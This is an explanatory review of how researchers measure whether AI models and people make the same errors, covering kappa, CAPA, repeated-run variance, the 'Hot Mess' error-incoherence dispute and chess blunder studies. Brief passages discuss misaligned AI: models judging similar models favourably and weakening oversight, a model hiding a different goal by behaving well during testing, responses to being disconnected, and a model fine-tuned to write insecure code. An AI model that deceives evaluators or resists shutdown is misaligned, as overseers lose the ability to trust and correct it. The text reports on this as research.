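*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) interprets a κ between 0 and 1 as the share of items on which a second system would copy the first one's result, right or wrong, if it chose those items at random and otherwise succeeded or failed independently with the same accuracy. In the example with 80% accuracy, copying half the items produces 10 shared errors per 100 items, and chance adds 2 more among the rest, which gives the 12 shared errors behind the κ of 0.5.

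If the accuracies differ, κ is the copying share multiplied by a factor for the mismatch:

$$\kappa = p_{copy} \times \frac{2p_1(1 - p_1)}{p_1(1 - p_2) + p_2(1 - p_1)}$$

The second system copies results from the first, whose accuracy is p₁. The factor is 1 whenever p₁ is one half. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend comparing several models with people on images that people get right half the time, because κ then equals the copying share for every model.

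This makes κ easier to interpret but doesn't remove its ceiling. If a person is wrong half the time, a model with 95% accuracy can copy at most a tenth of their results without making too many errors, so its κ with that person can't exceed 0.10. A positive κ also doesn't require any copying, since shared difficulty alone is enough to produce one, as in the Rasch example.

### How uncertain the values are

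Earlier studies usually reported κ between models and people without confidence intervals. Klein and colleagues calculate these intervals by bootstrapping. They draw 400 items at random with replacement from a test of 400, so that some items appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculate κ. They repeat this many times and use the range of the middle 95% of the values as the confidence interval.

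The intervals are wide. With a true κ of 0.5, they still span about 0.2 at 400 items, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in the 2021 comparison. For two systems with 80% accuracy, a standard approximation gives these intervals:

| Items | 95% interval around κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.29 to 0.71 |
| 400 | 0.39 to 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.43 to 0.57 |

Halving the width of the confidence interval for κ takes four times as many items. High accuracy widens the interval, because the errors carry most of the information. At 95% accuracy, 400 items contain only about 20 errors per system, and the interval is nearly twice as wide as at 80%. When accuracy is close to 100%, estimates of κ from small samples also tend to be too low, since a system that happens to make no errors in a sample gets a κ of zero.

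Klein and colleagues then recalculated the 2021 results with intervals and confirmed the main finding, that people agree with one another more than any of the 52 models agrees with people. The broad ranking of the models was fairly stable, but many differences between individual models were not statistically reliable, as every model's interval overlapped with its neighbours'. Across 10,000 resamples, the rankings had an average Kendall's τ of 0.88 with the original. τ is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in reversed order, so about 94% of pairs kept their order.

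Overlapping intervals are a rough test of whether two models differ, though. All the models classified the same images and were compared with the same people, so the two models in a pair share some noise. Bootstrapping the difference between them would cancel part of that noise and might separate some pairs whose intervals overlap.

The same weakness affects Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks vision models by their resemblance to the brain and includes error consistency among its measures. Brain-Score had not stored the models' answers to individual images, so Klein and colleagues simulated those answers with the copying model. CLIP stayed first, but any of the other models in the top ten could have been second.

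They advise that new experiments use at least 1,000 trials per test-taker and aim for accuracy around 75%, never above 90%. Accuracy of 50% would make κ easiest to interpret, but people lose motivation when they fail too often, so 75% is a compromise. They also want every study to report confidence intervals, and every benchmark that ranks models to report how stable the ranking is.

Frontier language models are too accurate on many exams for κ to be a useful measure of how closely their errors match people's. If a model is right 99% of the time and a person is right 60% of the time, their κ can't exceed 0.03, even if the person misses every item the model misses. Researchers who want to compare such a model with people need items that it misses more often.

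### Choosing the same wrong answer

Error consistency only records whether an answer is right, so two systems that give different wrong answers to the same question count as agreeing. For multiple-choice questions, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a version that takes the chosen option into account. They call it CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement. It has the same form as κ but different definitions of observed and expected agreement:

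$$c_{obs} = \text{average over questions of } \sum_o p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

$$c_{exp} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1 - \bar p_1)(1 - \bar p_2)}{k - 1}$$

In the first line, p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o. The sum is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from those probabilities. In the second line, p̄ is a model's average probability for the correct option and k is the number of options. Dividing by k − 1 assumes that independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options.

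Without access to probabilities, a researcher can give the chosen option a probability of 1. Suppose the two systems with 80% accuracy and 12 shared errors were answering questions with four options. κ on right and wrong is 0.5 in every row, but CAPA varies:

| Shared errors with the same wrong option | Observed agreement | CAPA |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 12 | 84% | 0.54 |
| 4 of 12 | 76% | 0.31 |
| 0 of 12 | 72% | 0.19 |

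Goel and colleagues applied CAPA, a similarity measure, to 130 language models on two sets of difficult questions, comparing each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more capable the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. Confidence could explain some of this trend, because stronger models may be surer of their answers, and two identical models get a CAPA of 1 only if they put all their probability on one option. But the trend also appeared with other similarity measures, and question difficulty explained little of it.

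Similar mistakes are a problem when one model checks another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models, without access to the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and this held for every judge after adjusting for the judged model's accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%). One plausible reason is that a judge that shares a misconception can't recognise it as an error.

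Similarity also seemed to limit what one model can learn from another. When Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, the stronger models gained more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. They acknowledge that these are correlations. Proving the cause would require making one model less similar to another without changing its capability.

Other researchers have found the same clustering. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked only at questions that both models in a pair missed. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time, but the models agreed substantially more often, especially if they were accurate or came from the same company. Two related Llama models chose the same wrong option 97% of the time.

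A third is a low baseline, because some wrong options are much more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore adjusts for how often the remaining models' wrong answers to the same question coincide. This is a fairer way to find pairs of models that are unusually alike. But the unadjusted figure is more useful for judging whether a second model would catch the first one's mistake, because an error that every model makes is the hardest to catch.

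Majority voting improves accuracy less when models make the same errors. If 15 models each answered 70% of questions correctly and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 95% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. On average, 87% of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option. Giving weaker models an equal vote probably also lowered the result.

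All of these comparisons are between models. To find out whether a model makes the same mistakes as people, researchers need to know how many people chose each wrong option, much as chess researchers compare a program's moves with the moves human players made.

### Agreement about skills but not about sentences

A model can find the same kinds of task hard as people do and still fail on different examples. Wu (2026), in *Exploring and Testing Skill-Based Behavioral Profile Annotation*, tested this with 300 Chinese sentences containing colour words in a metaphorical sense, such as the words for "red envelope" and "green card". Two people and GPT-5.4 labelled up to 14 features of each sentence, including word class, grammatical function and whether the tone was positive or negative. Wu treats each feature as a separate skill and compares what was hard for the people with what was hard for GPT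 at three levels:

| Level | Number compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | 12 | 0.881 |
| Sentences | 300 | 0.016 |
| Colour words | 30 | −0.142 |

The people and GPT largely agreed on which skills were hard. The correlation was 0.881 across only 12 skills, which is compatible with a true value from about 0.62 to 0.97. But whether the people had trouble with a particular sentence barely predicted whether GPT would.

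The study's definition of a correct answer weakens the second finding. A label counts as correct only if both people chose it, so wherever there is a correct label, both people are right by definition, and κ between a person's errors and GPT's would be zero. Wu instead measures human difficulty by how often the two people disagreed. But when they still disagreed after a second attempt, there was no correct label, so GPT's score leaves out many of the labels that people found hardest.

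GPT's sentence scores are also noisier than its skill scores, because each sentence score comes from about eight labels and each skill score from roughly 200 to 300. This noise would considerably weaken any real correlation across sentences. The near-zero result therefore rules out a strong link in the measured scores, but there could still be a moderate link in the underlying difficulty. More annotators, and correct labels from an independent expert, would allow a proper test of error consistency.

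Wu also calculated κ on the labels themselves. The two people reached 0.78 with each other, and GPT reached 0.60 with each of them. Each person had taken a second look at only the labels on which they had first disagreed, which could only raise their agreement. Three small open-weight models formed a separate cluster, with κ between 0.46 and 0.60 among themselves but only 0.26 to 0.29 with the people.

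## Repeated trials: separating stable mistakes from random ones

Researchers can also measure error consistency between repeated runs of the same model. Language models generate words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer in one run and a wrong one in the next. A single run therefore can't show whether a wrong answer is a stable mistake or a random one.

Two models that each get 70 of 100 items right can differ in how stable their mistakes are. One might miss the same 30 items every time. The other might have a 70% chance of getting each item right, so the items it misses vary randomly between runs. On a second run, the first model repeats all 30 mistakes, while the second repeats about nine, corrects about 21, and makes about 21 new ones. κ between the two runs is 1 for the first model and around 0 for the second.

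Real systems make both stable and random mistakes. *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark of causal reasoning for data-science agents, ran each task three times. Of the data-science errors that occurred at least once, 51.9% occurred in all three runs. The figure was 35.6% for reasoning errors and only 8.3% for failures of the tools or the software environment, which are mostly random.

Three runs give little information about any one item, though. A model that fails an item all three times could still have a success rate as high as 63% on it, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 30 failures in 30 runs, that upper limit drops to about 10%.

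### How much repetition improves a score

On a short benchmark, total scores can vary widely by chance. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 full runs of one configuration on the 95 tasks of LiveMCPBench, a test of tool use, with scores ranging from 57.9% to 76.8%. Some of that spread came from the grading, because the language model that acts as judge writes new criteria for each run. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a suite for repeated evaluation of reasoning, the best model beat the second-best model in only 88% of head-to-head runs.

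Averaging over runs removes this luck, but not the luck of which items the test happens to contain. If a model has accuracy p on n items and takes each item R times, the squared standard error of its score is:

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{R}\right]$$

Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in results that lies between items rather than between runs of the same item. When answers are scored as right or wrong, ρ is essentially κ between two runs. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured values from 0.59 to 0.95 for different models on a code benchmark. Unlimited repetition would shrink the standard error by only 23% at 0.59 and by less than 3% at 0.95, so adding items helps more.

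*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) also points out that analysts should not count reruns as new evidence. Suppose one model solves four items that another misses, and misses one that the other solves. A standard test gives a p-value of 0.375, so the difference could easily be chance. If both models give the same answers in each of ten runs and the analyst treats every answer as independent, the counts become 40 and 10 and the p-value drops to about 0.00002, even though the reruns added no information about which model is better.

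### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Statisticians have long split the error of a prediction into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the typical prediction and the truth, and variance is the scatter around the typical prediction. Statisticians usually measure both across many models trained on different data, whereas Hägele and colleagues measure them across many runs of one fixed model. They define error-incoherence as variance divided by error. It is 0 if every error is stable across runs and 1 if all of the error is scatter.

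The simplest version scores each run 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and uses squared error. If the model's success rate on an item is p, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p):

| Success rate | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

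The last column always equals the first, because dividing p(1 − p) by 1 − p leaves p. On a single item, error-incoherence is therefore just the success rate, so a model that improves from 50% to 90% scores as more incoherent. This conflicts with the measure's purpose, which Hägele and colleagues describe as separating the type of error from its rate.

Across a whole test the measure does contain more than accuracy. It is the total variance divided by the total error, which works out as the chance that a failed item succeeds on a rerun. A little algebra turns this into:

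$$\text{error-incoherence} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \kappa)$$

where κ is the error consistency between two runs of the same model. Four invented models show how the two factors combine:

| Model's behaviour on 100 items | Accuracy | κ between runs | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always misses the same 30 | 70% | 1 | 0 |
| Always passes 40, passes the other 60 half the time | 70% | 0.29 | 0.5 |
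| Passes every item 70% of the time | 70% | 0 | 0.7 |
| Passes every item 90% of the time | 90% | 0 | 0.9 |

Among the three models with 70% accuracy, error-incoherence correctly ranks the most erratic last. But the fourth model has a higher value than the third only because it is more accurate. So error-incoherence is a fair way to compare models of equal accuracy. When accuracy differs, κ between runs is safer, although it becomes noisy when errors are rare.

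### What *The Hot Mess of AI* found

Hägele and colleagues wanted to know whether capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by being, in their phrase, a hot mess. They ran the experiments in summer 2025 on Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 family. The tests were:

- GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU
- SWE-bench, on which a model has to fix reported problems in real software and unit tests check the result
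- safety questions, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected

Each of the 30 runs on a GPQA or MMLU question used one of ten sets of worked examples in the prompt, with three runs per set. The variation between runs therefore reflects both the choice of examples and chance. Thirty runs gave stable values for a whole test but not necessarily for single questions.

The most consistent result is that error-incoherence was higher in groups of questions on which a model reasoned longer on average. On SWE-bench, it was also higher in groups of tasks on which the model took more actions.

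Longer questions tend to be harder, so the researchers also split the runs on each question at the median length. The longer runs had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter ones, though accuracy was similar. This controls for the question but doesn't show that length causes error-incoherence. A model may reason longer in a run because it is unsure, and on some questions a long argument can lead to a wider range of defensible answers than a short one. When the researchers raised the reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, which would be surprising if length itself were the cause.

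The results for model size were mixed. On the MMLU questions that needed the least reasoning, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more stable than those of smaller ones. On the questions that needed the most reasoning, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, but this trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 family showed a similar pattern, while in Meta's Llama 3 family error-incoherence did not rise on the hardest questions.

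"Hard" here means hard for models. The length of a model's reasoning on a question correlated with that of other models, but it was about the same across the three hardest levels of GPQA's human difficulty labels. None of these results shows how stable a model's errors are on questions that people find hard.

### Does the main measure reward better models too?

On SWE-bench, Hägele and colleagues used squared error on unit tests that either pass or fail, so the identity above applies exactly to each test. For multiple-choice questions, their main measure instead uses log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer. The typical prediction is the geometric mean of the probabilities from all runs, rescaled to add up to 1. Bias is the log loss of that typical prediction, and variance is the rest of the average loss.

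The frontier models stated a probability for every option on GPQA and MMLU. The open-weight models gave a single letter, which counts as a probability of 1 for that option and almost 0 for the others. The choice makes a large difference. The table applies each version to a question with two options:

| Runs that favour the right answer | Squared error, single answers | Log loss, single answers | Log loss, model states 90% | Log loss, model states 99% |
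|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Nine in ten | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| All | no error | no error | 0 | 0 |

In the last two columns, the model assigns 90% or 99% probability to whichever answer it favours in that run. Error-incoherence no longer equals the success rate, and it drops to 0 for a model that assigns 90% to the right answer in every run, because its small error never varies. But error-incoherence still rises as the model goes from favouring the right answer in half of runs to favouring it in nine out of ten, and it rises more steeply for a more confident model. A higher value for the frontier models can therefore still reflect a better model, though the link is less automatic.

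The problem is worse when answers are single letters than it is with squared error. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) found from the formula that whenever a model's most common answer is right, nearly all of its error counts as variance. They also used the original code to score invented answers to a three-option question. A model that was right in eight of nine runs got the maximum value of 1.000, while a model that gave the same wrong answer in eight runs and the right one in the ninth got 0.125.

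Over a set of questions, this version of error-incoherence is roughly the number of runs that depart from the model's usual answer, divided by the number of runs that are wrong. For example, a small model might always give the same wrong answer to five of ten hard questions and be right 60% of the time on each of the others. It departs from its usual answer in 20% of runs and is wrong in 70%, so its error-incoherence is 0.29. A larger model that is right 90% of the time on each of the ten questions departs from its usual answer in only 10% of runs, but its error-incoherence is 1 because those are the only runs it gets wrong.

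Graham and colleagues then reanalysed the original answers from the three open-weight families with four other measures:

- the entropy of the answers, which is higher when they are spread over more options
- how often two runs disagree
- how often a run departs from the model's most common answer
- how often a model misses a question it usually gets right

On the hardest fifth of MMLU and on GPQA, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in every family. Larger models in these families therefore give more repeatable answers to hard questions, and the apparent trend towards less stable errors can come from the formula alone.

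The finding about length is better supported. Accuracy generally falls as reasoning gets longer, which should lower error-incoherence, but error-incoherence rose. On SWE-bench, average success on the unit tests also fell with the number of actions. By the identity above, error-incoherence can rise while accuracy falls only if κ between runs also falls, so the results on long tasks were less repeatable.

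The fall on easy questions is also in the opposite direction from the formula's bias, so the formula probably didn't cause it. Wrong answer keys could have, even if the models' behavior didn't change. If a question's key is wrong, a strong model will give the correct answer every time and appear to make a perfectly stable mistake. As real errors disappear, these questions make up a larger share of the measured errors. Hägele and colleagues assume that there are no wrong keys.

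### The dispute over the word "incoherence"

Hägele and colleagues originally called their measure "incoherence", as the conference abstract still does. In the blog post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that this name suggests a confused agent with no consistent aims. A model with tiny variance and even tinier bias would count as highly incoherent although it almost never fails. RobertM also argues that the results on size are mixed at best, since error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions for Gemma 3. He adds that experiments on small models don't justify conclusions about superintelligence.

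Another problem, raised by a commenter on the post, is that random behaviour is sometimes the best strategy. A good poker player bluffs unpredictably, and a writer may want a different draft each time. If the evaluation has one target outcome, it counts this variety as error.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, the paper's senior author, replied in detail. He apologised for sloppy parts of the accompanying blog post and corrected it to say that the measure concerns only the make-up of errors, not their number. The post now describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. He stood by the paper, arguing that if a model pursues a goal it wasn't trained for, it is better for that goal to vary between runs than to stay the same.

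That argument has some force, since a group of AI systems can hardly carry out a plan that each of them abandons in the next run. But the measure can't establish that a model would abandon its plans this way. A model also scores near 1 if it is right almost every time and its few failures are random, and this gives no information about what it would do outside the test. If a model behaved well during testing to hide a different goal, its measured errors could be few and random.

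Sohl-Dickstein says that more intelligent systems were clearly more incoherent in two of three settings. In one, a small group of people ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. In the other, researchers trained models of up to about 5 million parameters to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. Larger models reduced their bias faster than their variance. This shows that a model can learn the right target before it learns to reach it reliably, but a toy task with one known target is weak evidence about systems that learn many goals at once. Neither setting tested language models on ordinary tasks.

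### Averaging and voting

Combining several runs reduces variance but not bias. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged its stated probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance, measured with squared error, was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same.

For an item that a model gets right half the time, the squared bias and the variance are both 0.25. Averaging ten runs cuts the variance to 0.025, so error-incoherence falls from 0.5 to 0.09. Total error falls only from 0.5 to 0.275, and more runs can't bring it below 0.25. Averaging is also impractical when an agent's actions have permanent effects, such as deleting a database.

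Majority voting can increase errors when a model tends to give the wrong answer. On a question with two options, if a model is right 40% of the time, the majority of 25 runs is right only about 15% of the time, whereas 60% accuracy rises to about 85%. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting hurt small models on most of the hard science problems it examined, as expected when the most common answer is wrong.

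Repeatability is a weak sign that an answer is right. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* describes an experiment in which Iwase and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short and had the model write the rest again. Correct reasoning led back to its original answer more often than incorrect reasoning did in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The chance that ranking attempts by how often they returned to their original answer put a correct attempt above a wrong one on the same problem ranged from 54% to 80%; guessing would give 50%. Many wrong answers are therefore as repeatable as right ones.

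### Variation without a right answer

Measuring bias requires a standard to compare answers against, and researchers can sometimes use consistency among the answers as that standard. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether models' probability estimates obey the law of total probability, under which the chance of an event must equal the weighted average of its chances in each possible case. It asks some questions in three wordings. If the gap between the two sides of this equation scatters around zero, the model is only noisy, but if the gap stays on the same side of zero in every wording, the estimates contradict each other in a stable way.

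Graham and colleagues point out that even a perfectly consistent agent can give different answers to an open question if the question is ambiguous or the agent has no preference between the options. To limit both causes, they wrote 175 short questions that were high-stakes or had a clear answer, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They asked each one 20 times and had a language model sort the answers into incompatible positions.

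The 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06 positions per question, while a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned to write insecure code averaged about 2.4. When asked who it was, the fine-tuned model gave five incompatible identities in 20 runs. Safety researchers study such models as examples of misaligned AI, but this one has no stable character to study, which a count of bad answers alone would not show.

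### Succeeding every time

People who rely on a model may care more about its chance of succeeding every time than about its average score. Pass^k is the share of items on which a model succeeds in all of k runs. A model that always misses the same 30 of 100 items scores 70% for any k, while one with a 70% chance of success on each item in each run scores about 2.8% when k is 10.

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, varied the prompt instead of rerunning the same one. Their measure, reliable@k, requires a model to succeed on all k similar prompts. They took 541 prompts from IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions such as "at least 400 words", and added nine variants of each. Three variants reworded the request, three added a harmless extra instruction, and three changed a detail such as the word limit.

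| Model | Success on the original prompt | Success on all ten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 22.2% |

The order of the models changed too. Gemma 3 27B was 17th among the 26 open models on the original prompts but seventh on all ten.

These drops are large but smaller than independent failures would produce. If GPT-5 had an independent 4.1% chance of failing each prompt, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time. Qwen3-0.6B, at its own failure rate, would pass all ten less than 1% of the time. Assuming the variants are about as hard as the originals, failures must cluster on particular tasks.

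Dong and colleagues had the models choose the most likely next word at every step, so the drops come from the prompts, not chance. In a pilot experiment with Qwen3-8B, changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" made many cases fail. Such a failure is stable because the same prompt will produce it again, but it looks random to a user who never types the same request twice. Whether an error counts as bias or variance depends on what the researcher holds constant between runs.

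### Using success rates in item response models

An item response model can use success rates in place of single results. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* fits a 2PL to both at once. It maximises the same formula as the log-likelihood behind l_z, summed over all models, but X, the result on an item, can be any value from 0 to 1, such as an observed success rate or the probability that a model gives to the right option. A value of 0.9 counts as strong but imperfect performance, whereas a single run would count as a success nine times in ten and as a failure otherwise.

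In simulations, using known probabilities of a correct answer made item estimates considerably more precise. Adding 50 test-takers with known probabilities to 100 with right-or-wrong answers helped slightly more than adding 100 more with right-or-wrong answers. However, adding a few test-takers with right-or-wrong answers to a sample with known probabilities initially made the item estimates worse, because the method weights all observations equally.

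The probability a model assigns to the right answer can differ from its success rate. A model that assigns 40% to the right option and 20% to each of three wrong ones will succeed every time if it always outputs the most likely option. *Joint Estimation* combined two public collections of MMLU results, with 6,544 model entries in total. One collection recorded probabilities, and the other recorded whether each answer was right or wrong. For the 22 models in both, the right-or-wrong data generally gave higher ability estimates, but much of the gap disappeared when the probabilities were converted to the model's top choice. Counting successes over repeated runs avoids this mismatch, provided the prompts and settings are the same.

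Running one model 1,000 times measures that model's performance precisely, but estimating how difficult an item is for others requires testing more models.

Repeated runs show whether a model fails the same items each time, which a fitted curve does not. A predicted failure rate of 12% for items at one difficulty level could mean that the model fails each item in 12% of runs, or that it always fails 12% of the items and always passes the rest. Both produce the same kind of single-run data. If a model fails an easy item in all 30 runs, luck is not a plausible explanation, and the analyst should look for a gap in the model's knowledge, a faulty question or a grading error.

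A model's stable errors may still be unlike any human's, as Model B's repeated misses on the three easiest items would be. There is also no direct human standard for how stable errors should be, because people remember a question and their earlier answer, while a model can start afresh each time. To measure how much human mistakes vary, researchers usually have to compare many people of similar ability on the same item.

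## Chess: measuring and imitating mistakes at each level of skill

Online chess continually produces data that few tests provide, namely answers from many people of similar ability to the same items. Each position is an item, and each move is an answer. Chess engines, programs that have been stronger than any human since about 2005, can evaluate how good a move is, and every regular player has a rating that measures skill. Most of the studies below use games from Lichess, a free website where people were playing more than a million games a day by 2020. Researchers can use these records to find out which mistakes players at a given level make and whether a program that imitates that level makes the same ones.

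### Ratings as a Rasch scale

The standard rating system is named after the physicist Arpad Elo. It predicts a player's expected score against an opponent, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half:

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_1 - R_2)/400}}$$

R₁ is the player's rating and R₂ is the opponent's. After each game, the player's rating rises or falls according to the difference between the actual score and the expected score, E.

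The Elo formula is the Rasch model in different units, with the opponent's rating in place of item difficulty. Since 10 equals e^2.303, the formula is the logistic function of (R₁ − R₂)/174, so one logit is about 174 rating points.

| Rating lead | In logits | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.58 | 64% |
| 200 | 1.15 | 76% |
| 400 | 2.30 | 91% |
| 600 | 3.45 | 97% |

As on any Rasch scale, only differences between Elo ratings have meaning, so a rating of 1500 on one website can represent a different level of skill from 1500 on another. Like a total score, an Elo rating also doesn't show what kinds of mistakes a player makes. Two players rated 1500 win equally often, but one may lose because of simple oversights and the other because of poor long-term plans. Telling them apart requires judging each move.

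### What counts as a blunder

Engines such as Stockfish score positions in centipawns, where 100 centipawns is roughly the value of one pawn. Losing the same number of centipawns can matter a great deal or hardly at all, as *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) explains: giving up a pawn in a level position may turn a draw into a loss, but a player who is far ahead will still win. Researchers therefore convert centipawns into a chance of winning. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, use the formula from Lichess, in which x is the player's advantage in centipawns:

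$$W = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.00368x}}$$

The same loss of 100 centipawns then has quite different costs:

| Advantage before the move | Advantage after it | Winning chance lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100 | 9.1 points |
| 300 | 200 | 7.5 points |
| 1,000 | 900 | 1.1 points |

The size of loss that counts as a blunder varies between studies. The Maia researchers, whose models are described below, set the threshold at 10 percentage points. Lichess calls a loss of 10 to 20 points an inaccuracy, 20 to 30 a mistake, and more than 30 a blunder. From a level position, the Maia threshold is about 110 centipawns and the Lichess threshold about 377, so blunder rates from different studies are often not comparable. Human annotators often disagree with the engine about inaccuracies, so *Hallucinations on the Board* left out the 60 of its 325 positions in which the move was an inaccuracy.

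Chess engines can misjudge a move or prefer one of two moves that lead to the same result. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, avoided these problems by using tablebases, which list the exact result under best play for every position with up to six pieces. They counted a move as a blunder only if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. This method identifies blunders with certainty, but it only works for endgames.

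### Estimating a rating from the moves

Move quality can also replace game results as the evidence for a player's skill. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, had an engine score the available moves in each position and modelled the probability that a player would choose each one:

$$y_i = e^{-(\delta_i/s)^c} \qquad p_i = p_0^{1/y_i} \qquad \sum_i p_i = 1$$

Here δ is how much worse a move is than the best one, in pawns, after a scaling that shrinks losses when one side is well ahead, and p₀ is the probability that the player chooses the best move. Sensitivity, s, describes how well a player distinguishes between moves of similar quality, and is lower for stronger players. Consistency, c, describes how reliably a player avoids moves they can tell are worse.

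Suppose a position has three legal moves: the best one, one that loses 0.1 pawns, and one that loses 0.5. With the parameters that Regan and Haworth fitted for two rating levels, the formula gives:

| Rating | s | c | Best move | Loses 0.1 | Loses 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 0.080 | 0.513 | 68% | 31% | 0.7% |
| 1600 | 0.168 | 0.436 | 60% | 32% | 7.8% |

The stronger player finds the best move only slightly more often but makes the bad mistake about a tenth as often. The difference in best moves is similarly small in real tournament games from 2006 to 2009, where players rated about 2700 chose the engine's first move 56.3% of the time and players rated about 1600 chose it 42.9% of the time. Over a game with 30 scored moves, luck alone gives that percentage a standard deviation of about 9 points, so the percentage from one game barely separates a world-class player from a club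 player.

Regan and Haworth also fitted their model to games from 1976 to 1979 and from 1991 to 1994. At each rating level, the sensitivity was nearly the same in every period. A rating of 2500 therefore indicated about the same quality of play for three decades, even though ratings depended only on results against other players of the time.

FIDE, the world chess federation, uses Regan's system to look for players who secretly consult an engine. As *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026) describes it, the test compares how often a player chose the engine's first move with how often someone of that rating should:

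$$z = \frac{\text{actual matches} - \text{expected matches}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

If r is the predicted probability of a match in a position, the expected number of matches is the sum of r over all positions, and the standard deviation is the square root of the sum of r(1 − r). With r at 0.5 in each of 200 positions, the expected number is 100 and the standard deviation is 7.1, so 129 matches give a z-score of 4.1. The usual threshold is about 4.

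The statistic is closely related to l_z, but the expected skill comes from the player's rating rather than the moves under suspicion, so strange moves don't distort the prediction they are tested against. However, the test uses only the total number of matches and ignores their order. If z follows the normal curve, an honest player exceeds a z of 4 by luck about once in 30,000 tests, so screening 100,000 honest performances would produce about three false alarms.

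*Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess* (2026) uses centipawn losses directly in rating updates, so that a rating reflects both how well someone played and whether they won.

### Skill, time and the position

A player's skill, the time left on the clock and the position could all affect the chance of a blunder. Anderson and colleagues compared these factors using 24.6 million moves from three-minute amateur games on the Free Internet Chess Server and 880,000 moves from games between leading tournament players. All the moves came from endgames that tablebases cover.

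They measured the difficulty of a position by its blunder potential, β, the share of legal moves that are blunders. A player who chose at random would blunder with probability β. Real players do much better, and a simple model fits them well. It assumes that a player is k times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder:

$$P(\text{blunder}) = \frac{\beta}{k(1 - \beta) + \beta}$$

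The best fit was a k of about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the tournament players:

| Blunder potential | Amateurs | Tournament players |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.9 | 37.5% | 8.3% |

This, too, is a Rasch model, although the paper doesn't present it as one. The log-odds of avoiding a blunder are ln k − ln(β/(1 − β)), which is an ability minus a difficulty. The two groups of players are 1.9 logits apart, while the positions in the table span 4.4 logits. (These logits describe single moves and can't be converted at 174 points each, because a game's result depends on dozens of moves.)

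The position was by far the best predictor of individual blunders. Half the amateur moves in Anderson and colleagues' sample were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Features of the position predicted blunders with 75% accuracy, the players' ratings with 55%, and the time left with 53%. Adding ratings or time to the position features didn't help. A player rated 1800 should score 97% against one rated 1200, but this advantage accumulates over many moves and is hard to see in any one of them.

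A player's rating predicts blunders better when the position is held constant. For 25 positions that each had more than 500 recorded blunders, rating alone predicted blunders with 62% accuracy. The lower accuracy of ratings in the mixed sample therefore partly reflects how much the positions varied.

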